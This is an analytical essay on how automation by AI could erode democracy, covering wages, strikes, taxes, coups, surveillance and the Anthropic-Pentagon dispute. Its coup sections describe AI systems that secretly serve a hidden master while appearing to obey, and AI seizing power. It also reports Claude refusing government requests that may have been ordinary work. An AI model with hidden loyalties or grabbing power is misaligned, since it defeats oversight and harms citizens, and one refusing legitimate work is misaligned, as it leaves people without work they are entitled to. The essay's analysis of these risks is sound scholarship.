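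Garfinkel thinks automation would reverse much of this. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' labour. Most people would live on welfare payments and a few on investments. Voters would have more reason to demand radical redistribution, because the gap between rich and poor would be wider, taking money from the rich would disrupt production less, and the rich could hardly claim to have earned it by working. Elites would gain nothing from even moderate redistribution, since other people's health and education would no longer contribute to growth. He suggests that democracy may flourish only in the period between industrialisation and automation. He thinks this is more likely than not, but says nobody can be confident about it.

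The argument combines forecasts about the economy with inferences about politics.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Machines do most work more cheaply than people, and wages fall | Economic forecast |
| Strikes stop less production | Economic forecast |
| Tax revenue shifts from wages to profits | Economic forecast, but governments choose the tax rates |
| Schooling and health care no longer pay for themselves | Economic forecast |
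| Governments therefore spend less on them | Political inference |
| Rulers respond less to ordinary people | Political inference |

Someone could accept every economic forecast in the table and still expect democracy to survive.

### Would human labour lose its value?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The economist David Autor and three colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans in 2018 worked in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Many economists expect AI to create new work in the same way. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI may be able to do the new work too. A person using a calculator still has to know which sums to do, whereas an AI system may be able to work that out as well as do the sums.

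Much therefore depends on how quickly AI systems learn new occupations compared with people. If people need five years to learn a new occupation and an AI system needs five months, the occupation may never employ many people.

People might also stay valuable because machines can do nearly, but not quite, everything. Suppose making a product takes ten one-hour tasks, and machines take over nine of them at almost no cost. A worker can now make ten units in the time it took to make one. If customers buy ten times as many, employers need as many workers as before and can afford to pay them much more. If customers buy only twice as many, employers need a fifth of the workers. Once a machine can do the last task for $2 an hour, employers have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

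Rising wages would therefore not show that the pessimists are wrong. In one simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. But wages in their model can also keep rising if automation is slow enough that some work always remains for people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about life after human work loses its value, presents the collapse as the default outcome. The model can't establish that collapse is the default, because its result depends on assumptions about the hardest human tasks and how fast machines master them.

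People who are worse than machines at everything might still find work, because using the machines for other tasks could be more profitable. That wouldn't guarantee them a living wage. Drago and Laine cite three reasons from the researcher Matthew Barnett. If AI adds enormously to the supply of labour while the stock of buildings and equipment grows more slowly, wages fall and equipment becomes valuable. Because the supply of land is fixed, landowners may take a growing share of income. People also need a minimum income to survive, and competition with machines could push wages below it.

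In 2021, Boix thought AI was more likely to replace all but highly skilled workers than to replace everyone. He relied on Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's forecast that drivers, clerks and factory workers were most at risk and people who develop new ideas least. Four years later, Drago and Laine expected AI to take over office work first, because robotics seemed further off than software that could do most intellectual work. If they are right, AI will first threaten people with degrees, savings and political connections, who may be better able to defend their jobs than factory workers were.

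Drago and Laine call their forecast "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. At first, most companies would hire fewer graduates rather than dismiss anyone. As the systems improved, companies would lay off junior staff, perhaps during a recession, and later their managers. Eventually only the top executives would remain, and a few companies would have no people at all. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs and clients who pay for prestige could slow this down, and they describe the company with no people as their most speculative stage.

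### What had happened to jobs and wages?

Evidence from the United States gives some support to the idea that AI will hurt young workers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Even so, AI may not explain the whole decline, because software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

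*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no such effect in Denmark. They combined surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations with official records of pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. The records covered only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and an average can hide losses among the youngest workers.

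At the end of 2025, only about 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in any part of their business. That figure is a poor measure of how much work AI was doing, since a firm that only drafted emails with a chatbot could count as a user.

If machines were replacing people throughout the economy, labour's share of national income should fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the American share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. Boix cites estimates that it fell from about 64 per cent in the decades after the Second World War to 58 per cent, and that labour's share across 59 countries fell by 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2013. The two descriptions differ partly because economists disagree about how to count the income of the self-employed. Either way, the change is small compared with what the pessimists expect. If the share kept falling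 at the rate seen in those 59 countries, it would take more than two centuries to halve from 60 per cent.

Most of that decline also came before AI could do much office work. Boix gives one reason to connect the decline with technology. In American industries that spend heavily on research, labour's share fell from 80 per cent in the mid-1970s to 60 per cent in 2011, while in other industries it did not change. But the research-heavy industries also moved production abroad, so automation may not be the main cause.

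### How much force would strikes lose?

A strike works when an employer loses production that it can't easily replace. In 1972, striking British coal miners caused power cuts within weeks and won a large pay rise. When they struck again in 1984, the government had built up stocks of coal and power stations burned more oil. The miners held out for a year and lost. AI could give employers a substitute for many kinds of labour, and unlike the coal stocks, it would not run out.

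*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people would lose other ways to exert economic pressure. Some industries now struggle to recruit because people consider them harmful, but they could use AI workers instead. Boycotts would matter less if ordinary consumers bought a smaller share of what companies sold.

Strikes would lose their force later in some jobs than in others. In the ten-task example, the people who do the last task still done by humans can stop all production. Electricians at data centres might be in that position for a while, as Iran's oil workers were in 1978. But the electricians would probably bargain mainly for themselves, as airline pilots do now.

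In many countries, strikes became a weaker threat long before AI. Boix notes that about a third of American workers belonged to unions just after the Second World War, compared with around 10 per cent today. American democracy lasted through most of that decline, which suggests it did not depend on strong unions alone.

### A rich country's budget without most of its wages

Governments depend heavily on wages for their revenue. OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that taxes in the organisation's 38 member countries averaged 33.7 per cent of GDP in 2023. Social contributions brought in 8.8 per cent of GDP and payroll taxes 0.5 per cent. Income tax on employees' pay averaged another 6.0 per cent in the 29 countries where the OECD (2025) could separate it from other income tax. Together these come to 15.3 per cent of GDP, or about 45 per cent of all tax revenue. The total is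 approximate because the averages cover different groups of countries and the self-employed pay some of the contributions.

If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 30 per cent while GDP and tax rates stayed the same, capital's share would rise from 40 to 70 per cent. Existing taxes on companies and investments would then raise more, making up part of the revenue lost from taxes on labour.

| | Before (% of GDP) | After (% of GDP) |
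|---|---|---|
| Taxes on employees' pay, including social contributions | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Corporate tax and income tax on investments | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| All other taxes | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Total | 33.7 | 29.3 |

The government would be short by 4.4 per cent of GDP, about an eighth of its revenue. To close the gap, it would have to raise its average tax on capital income from about 11 to 17 per cent, still well below the roughly 25 per cent it now takes from wages. If the extra profits moved abroad and taxes on capital raised no more than before, the gap would be 7.7 per cent of GDP, more than a fifth of revenue.

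The actual loss could be larger. Income tax usually takes a smaller share of lower pay, so halving wages would more than halve its revenue. Sales taxes would raise less if the owners of capital saved most of their gains, and more people would claim benefits. But growth could offset all of this. If GDP doubled while labour's share halved, total wages would stay the same, and the government would collect as much tax from them as before.

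So a government could probably replace the lost revenue, as long as it could tax capital effectively. The bigger change would be in who paid it. After closing the gap, the government in this example would get only 23 per cent of its revenue from taxes on employees' pay, so it would depend less on their cooperation and have to worry more about companies that could leave.

The effect would vary between countries. Personal income tax and social contributions bring in 65 per cent of tax revenue in Germany but only 15 per cent in Chile, which relies much more on sales and corporate taxes. Chile has nonetheless been a democracy since 1990, so a government evidently doesn't have to tax wages directly to answer to its people, though Chileans pay most of their sales taxes out of wages.

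In the mid-2020s, rich countries still relied on workers for revenue at least as much as before. Taxes reached a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributed the rise to taxes on labour. In the European Union, labour's share of tax revenue rose from 51.1 per cent in 2023 to 51.5 per cent in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth* (2026). The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing a typical single worker in 2025, the most since 2016.

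Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries the OECD studied, while the share from investment income usually rose. Even so, income tax on pay grew as a share of GDP in 18 of them.

### Who would pay for schools and hospitals?

A government that relies on taxes from work has a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated. Suppose it spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, and the child later pays $250,000 more in tax as a result. If automation halves the amount that schooling adds to wages, the extra tax falls to $125,000 and the government loses $25,000.

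Families and companies might stop investing in skills before AI can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that someone who expects machines to take over an occupation has little reason to spend years training for it. Fewer people would then have the skills, which would give employers another reason to automate. An occupation could be automated this way even if it would otherwise have survived.

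Boix thinks companies and voters could also stop agreeing about public spending. In the twentieth century, businesses benefited from healthy, educated workers, and voters wanted schools and hospitals for themselves and their children. AI companies that employed only a small part of the population might oppose paying for everyone else. People with no prospect of a well-paid job might prefer cash to training.

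But self-interest explains only part of why employers supported public education. Von Knebel observes that the benefits of schooling can take decades to arrive and are spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner gained little by paying for it. Governments must have had other reasons, such as winning votes or teaching loyalty to the nation.

OECD governments also spend heavily on people who no longer work. Public pensions cost them around 8 per cent of GDP on average, and old people receive much of the health care as well. This is probably the best evidence that voters can get money from a government without being economically useful to it. The comparison with people who never work is imperfect, because pensioners paid contributions for decades and nearly everyone expects to become one.

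### What would happen in poorer countries?

Boix expects automation to do more damage to democracy in poorer countries. Many of them industrialised by offering cheap labour to foreign companies. If robots did the work, a company would save on transport by putting its factory near its customers. That would usually mean moving production back to a rich country, which would regain few of the jobs.

Middle-income countries could then lose the export markets that their growing middle classes depended on. The poorest countries might never industrialise. Their governments would have less money to help people who lost work and, where elections were already weak, would face little pressure from voters to help. Boix thinks some democracies would become more fragile and some dictatorships less likely to democratise.

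The outcome depends partly on how much the machines cost. Boix notes that if they became as cheap as mobile phones, even poor countries could set up automated factories to supply their own people. His political forecast also relies on his view that growth and equality help democracy, which other researchers dispute. Even if they are right, governments in poor countries have fewer ways to compensate people for lost wages.

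### Would rulers stop responding?

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways people influence governments and companies. They do it deliberately when they vote, protest or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because governments and companies need their work and so have to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more than voting, and that it is hard to notice because it has never been absent. For the same reason, the claim is hard to test. The paper's main evidence comes from oil states, most of which never had strong elections.

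People could lose influence in this way without anyone seizing power, because competition could push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI even if they would rather keep people in charge. People could become much richer at the same time, which would hide the change. In the paper's worst case, AI systems would compete with people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities. This outcome, the most speculative part of the argument, would require governments not to act even as their people became desperate.

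Drago and Laine compare the effect to the resource curse. In their "intelligence curse", governments and companies get their income from AI and lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some rulers whose income comes from oil neglect their citizens. They think this is avoidable, because people can choose to develop AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them. But the competitive pressure they describe would make this hard, since a company that kept its junior staff would still face the same rivals.

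Von Knebel gives five reasons why AI could weaken democracy. Rulers would need fewer soldiers and educated workers, because AI could do their work. Autocrats could process more information. The governments with the fewest scruples might gain most, because they would use AI most carelessly. Better weapons could protect autocrats from coups. Inequality could also rise. He considers the automation of work and rising inequality the greatest threats.

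These five reasons overlap, so together they are weaker than five independent ones. For example, inequality would rise mainly because wages fell, and it might not rise much if most people owned shares in the machines. Von Knebel also accepts that the evidence on AI and inequality is inconclusive. Some research finds that AI narrows gaps between people in the same occupation.

Broad ownership of capital could replace lost wages, and Boix thinks AI might encourage it by making machines cheap enough for many people to set up small businesses. But most people now own little capital. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly 90 per cent of household-owned shares, and the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. Small shareholders would also depend on courts and governments to protect their property, and might have little to bargain with if their rulers decided to take it.

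The strongest objection to this argument is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Boix expects elections to correct much of the damage, because politicians who ignore a struggling majority will lose to others who offer retraining, redistribution or limits on the technology. He counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income per person above $10,000 in 1996 dollars. V-Dem has since classified Hungary, which is richer than that, as an electoral autocracy from 2018. More importantly, all these rich democracies needed their workers, so we can't infer from their record how elections would fare without that need.

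Boix warns that elections can correct the damage only if politicians still answer to voters. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012. Owners of AI could also donate their profits to campaigns to keep taxes low and competitors out.

How hard the rich would fight redistribution might depend on economic growth. In the earlier example, an elite that makes up a tenth of the population receives 60 per cent of national income. Suppose automation raises its share to 95 per cent. To give everyone else the 40 per cent they had before, voters would have to take more than a third of the elite's income, and the elite might well support a coup to prevent that. But if automation had also tripled the size of the economy, voters could restore everyone else's old standard of living by taking only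 about 9 per cent of the elite's income. The elite might accept that to avoid conflict, although voters might not be content with their old standard of living while the rich became several times richer.

Whether the owners can move their wealth also matters, because the rich are more willing to accept democracy when they can escape high taxes. Boix expects AI to make capital more mobile, while von Knebel fears it will be less mobile, like oil, so Boix is more hopeful that democracy will survive. But if owners can escape taxes by leaving, voters will find it harder to replace their lost wages with public money, and democracy could survive but do little for them.

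Even successful redistribution would make people more dependent on their government. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state that paid most people's income would gain power over them just as it stopped depending on their taxes. Pensioners are already in a similar position, but working relatives and voters who expect to retire help to protect their payments. If hardly anyone worked, people could still vote for larger payments, but the government could cancel the election without losing much work or revenue.

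## What would change if AI replaced soldiers, police and officials?

A government that cancelled an election would need people to enforce the decision. Officials would have to close the polling stations, and police or soldiers would have to face anyone who protested. David Hume observed in 1741 that even an emperor who could drive his subjects like cattle had to win over his own guards.

Officials can refuse orders too. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next most senior official carried out the order. Nixon needed only one official to obey, but the refusals turned the dismissal into a scandal. He resigned less than ten months later, when the House of Representatives was about to impeach him.

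A revolt is much more likely to succeed if soldiers, police and officials won't act against it, so their willingness to obey affects how much everyone else can demand of the ruler. If machines did these jobs, the outcome would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials flew to Crimea, where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday, and demanded a state of emergency. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed two days later, that would have moved much of Moscow's power to the Soviet republics. Gorbachev refused, so they cut his telephone lines and kept him in his villa. The next morning they announced that he was ill, that the vice-president had taken over and that a committee of eight would run the country. The committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who together commanded,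 on paper, nearly every armed force in the Soviet Union.

They sent about 4,000 soldiers and hundreds of armoured vehicles into Moscow but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic in June. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. A few tank crews joined him, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building. That evening the main news programme on state television, which the committee supposedly controlled, showed Yeltsin on the tank.

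The committee's generals planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers who went to look at the crowd reported that an attack would kill a great many people. Members of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, didn't want to take part, and the commanders of the airborne troops and the air force would no longer support the plan. The attack never took place, but three men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. In the morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

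Most accounts of who refused come from people who took part and had good reason to exaggerate their courage. Some of them probably just stalled until they could see who was winning. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers mainly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when everyone in the armed forces expects it to. If that is right, stalling is normal, and the television report may have mattered as much as the tanks that changed sides, because it showed every officer in the country that others were resisting.

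### How often armies refuse

Armies often obey their rulers. Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer (2018) examined forty nonviolent mass protests against authoritarian governments and found that the army suppressed the protest in nearly half of them. The next most common response was to side with the protesters, and the army seized power itself in only six cases. Rulers tended to fall when the army changed sides, and democracy often followed, whereas a coup usually produced another dictator. This doesn't prove that the soldiers' choice decided the outcome, since officers may abandon a ruler because he is already losing.

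A single officer's refusal can also fail to stop an operation. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, his army went in under other officers, and a court sent him to prison for five years.

Rulers try to recruit people who won't refuse orders. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy hires many of its police and soldiers from other countries and few from its own Shia majority. When huge protests began in 2011, its forces stayed loyal, and about 1,000 Saudi soldiers arrived to support them. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would take this old policy further.

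### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of what machines could change. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, administration and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. It stresses that such systems were far beyond what AI could do at the time of writing.

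Their main worry is a workforce openly loyal to one leader. Human employees have consciences and careers, and a leader has to keep earning their support, whereas he could have a machine's loyalty specified in advance. He might do this without planning a coup. A president might want his orders carried out quickly, or a company's managers might reject ethical limits that slowed the work. Both would then have a workforce that could help them seize power if they ever wanted to.

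An AI system might also appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that developed it. Inspectors might miss this, especially if the company's AI was much more advanced than theirs. Even if machines replaced no soldiers, a few people with exclusive access to the best systems could get much better strategic advice than their opponents, or become much better at breaking into computers.

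Automating only part of an army could still matter. Suppose a president needs 30 military units to hold the capital illegally, and each commander he approaches has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the plan secret, independently of the others (the numbers are the author's own).

| Units that are machines loyal to him | Commanders he must approach | Chance that none of them warns anyone |
|---|---|---|
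| 0 | 30 | 21% |
| 15 | 15 | 46% |
| 25 | 5 | 77% |
| 30 | 0 | Nobody to warn |

Military coups are common in world history, with more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, but they are very rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this rarity to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing those soldiers with AI would remove that protection. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says American troops strongly oppose breaking the law, but thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to obey the president.

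Established democracies are also vulnerable to executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples. Such leaders still need judges, civil servants and police to go along with each step, and have to offer them some justification. They could be more brazen if AI systems did those jobs. A war or other emergency would make it easier to deploy such systems before anyone had decided whom they should obey.

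Competition between states might not protect democracy. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that countries have needed healthy, empowered citizens to be competitive, and that AI would reverse this. If so, democracies would lose one of the advantages that von Knebel thinks have sustained them.

The argument is convincing about what such machines would make possible, but less so about how a leader would get them. Legislators would have to pay for them, courts might have to approve them, and generals would have to accept being replaced. All three groups have reasons to object. Automation might leave people less protected from a president, but it could also make some coups against the president harder, because a rebellious colonel can't persuade a robot to follow him if its orders need approval from several people.

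The description of *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution with Davidson as the guest, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. This is a personal judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. But some people in the industry seem to take the danger seriously, since Forethought says it is advising staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has identified.

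### Surveillance

Governments need people to watch their opponents as well as to fight them. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 people in the country, along with well over 150,000 informants. AI could do much of this work, and facial recognition already does some of it.

The best evidence that it works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of nearly three million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter of these episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its police and security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter.

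It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. To address this problem, the researchers looked at kinds of weather that made unrest more likely on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. They checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more facial recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in AI did reduce the effect of the weather, by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras without AI had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

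The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half (calculated for this report from the published figures). Unrest that depends on the weather may also be the easiest kind to prevent. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is unusually direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to keep control. The purchases also helped the AI industry. Two years after winning its first contract from a security agency in an area with unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms were also about three times as likely to start exporting.

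In a later working paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest.

Surveillance may also change how governments treat people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. Afterwards, local governments spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everybody fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, but only has to arrest them once it can. If he is right, surveillance can reduce people's bargaining power even if they still have their jobs.

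But surveillance has not made protest impossible. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's covid restrictions. Police traced and detained some of them, yet within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. It may have had reasons besides the protests, since the virus was already spreading quickly.

### What governments had automated by late 2026

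In Ukraine, drones had become the main weapon, but armies still needed soldiers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. People flew nearly all of these drones. Because jamming can break the link between pilot and drone, both sides had started to use software that follows a target over the last few hundred metres, usually after a person has chosen it. Russia was still recruiting several hundred thousand soldiers a year, and it offered them large bonuses but no say in government.

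The United States planned to spend much more on military autonomy. The Trump administration wanted nearly $54 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Banner and Backbone's defence industry newsletter, *This Week in Palantalk*. The money was in a bill that needed a Republican majority, and analysts expected the bill to fail after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. This suggests that elected politicians could still slow the automation of force by refusing to fund it.

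AI had also entered government offices, mostly to help officials rather than replace them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the American military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and put it in charge of public contracts, but the prime minister remained legally responsible for it.

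Australia's government replaced officials' judgement with software in 2015, when it began using a simple program, without any AI, to estimate whether welfare recipients owed money. Staff had previously checked such cases themselves. The government used the program to demand about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who did not legally owe it, and stopped relying on its calculations only in late 2019, when it faced defeat in court. Many officials had known that the method was doubtful, but the government no longer needed them to approve each demand.

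### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court over limits on military AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms. It refused, and in early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

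These two uses would most reduce a government's dependence on willing soldiers and police. ČT24's *Firma Anthropic uspěla u soudu ve sporu s Pentagonem*, citing the news site Semafor, reports that the surveillance limit also affected agencies outside the armed forces, including the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration authorities.

Two courts, applying different laws, disagreed about the government's response. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her observation that only days before Hegseth declared the company a risk, he had proposed forcing it to supply its technology. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government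 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform tasks the department thought necessary.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In late November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him and adds that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with the company broke down.

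Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?* reports that Michael had earlier celebrated the ruling by saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". His objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. A company's limits also differ from a soldier's refusal, because a few people at the company decide in advance what its systems will do everywhere, while thousands of soldiers can each judge the order in front of them.

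The limits didn't restrict the Pentagon for long, either. By September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier's refusal, like one general's refusal in Beijing, works only if the others refuse too.

Some other AI companies have set similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon bar the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. Since the Pentagon kept working with OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic may have been less about the limits than about who had the final say over them.

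### Would the machines obey?

The argument about coups mostly assumes that AI systems do what their controllers want, which was far from certain in late 2026. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in praising its products, considers today's models too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own.

A ruler who can't trust his machines is weaker than one who can, but this does little to protect the people he rules. Soldiers in Moscow hesitated because of what they would have had to do to the crowd. A machine is no more likely to malfunction when its orders are cruel, and protesters can't appeal to it. It might also attack without orders.

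Forethought argues that a leader would be less likely to use AI for a coup if it visibly disobeyed. A system that only appears to obey is more dangerous, because it could help a leader take power and later take that power from him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats seizure of power by AI and seizure of power by the humans who control it as separate dangers. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the danger from AI itself, but on its own it would make the systems more useful to an aspiring dictator.

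Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which might restore the check that soldiers and officials now provide. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes court records in which Claude already declined government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Those requests may have been ordinary intelligence work. The refusals show why commanders dislike such training, since a system cautious enough to refuse to take part in a coup might also refuse a legitimate task at a critical moment.

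A machine that obeyed the law would also have to know what the law required. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the orders came from the proper ministries, and the committee behind the coup claimed that the vice-president had lawfully replaced a sick president. The machine would have had to work out that Gorbachev was not ill. Soldiers could refuse because they didn't want to shoot people, without settling the legal question. Obeying the law also wouldn't help much once a leader had changed it. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to pass a new constitution in 2011.

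Copies of one AI model would also tend to make the same decision. Suppose each soldier has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order (the numbers are again the author's own). In a force of 1,000, about 50 will refuse, and the others will notice. If 1,000 robots run one model with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, usually none will refuse and occasionally all will. A ruler might fear that small chance of total failure more than he fears 50 reluctant soldiers. But he could test a copy of the model first, which the generals in Moscow could not do with their troops.

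For some time, machines would also need people to repair them, supply them and keep their data centres running. Those people could refuse to work, and because they would be fewer than today's soldiers, police and officials, each refusal would matter more. But a ruler would have fewer people to pay, watch and vet for loyalty, so he could treat them very well.

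## Will advanced AI be held by a few or widely shared?

If machines replace soldiers and officials, power goes to whoever has the machines. A government or company that had the only good ones would need nobody else's cooperation, so everyone else would lose their bargaining power. But if many people had machines that were nearly as good, none of them could impose their will on all the rest. Orwell drew a similar distinction between expensive and cheap weapons, but AI is both, because training a leading model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing.

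AI could also be common among governments and rare among everyone else. If the American and Chinese governments had equally good systems and nobody else had any, neither could dominate the other, but that balance wouldn't protect people in either country from their own government.

### Why a few might hold it

Private companies pay for most of the progress in AI. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

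Much of this money buys computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model in 2025 with about 24 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, but few organisations could afford even a fraction of that computation. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

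Even after a model is finished, computing power limits how many copies of it can work at the same time, so giving everybody the same model would not make them equally powerful. A person with one good computer might run a single copy, while a company with a large data centre could run a great many.

Companies can also keep their best systems to themselves. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. There are good safety reasons for such limits, but they let the company decide who gets the strongest tools. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

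A lead may also grow by itself. If AI can do AI research, whoever has the best models and the most chips may improve their AI fastest. Segal thinks middle-sized AI powers such as India and Japan would then never catch up.

### Why it might spread

Some companies publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So a short lag can still mean a substantial difference in ability.

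Followers need much less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. Followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and from the answers the leaders' models give, so catching up may take less computing power only while someone else develops the leading models first.

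Running the models is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models in the world within a year. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

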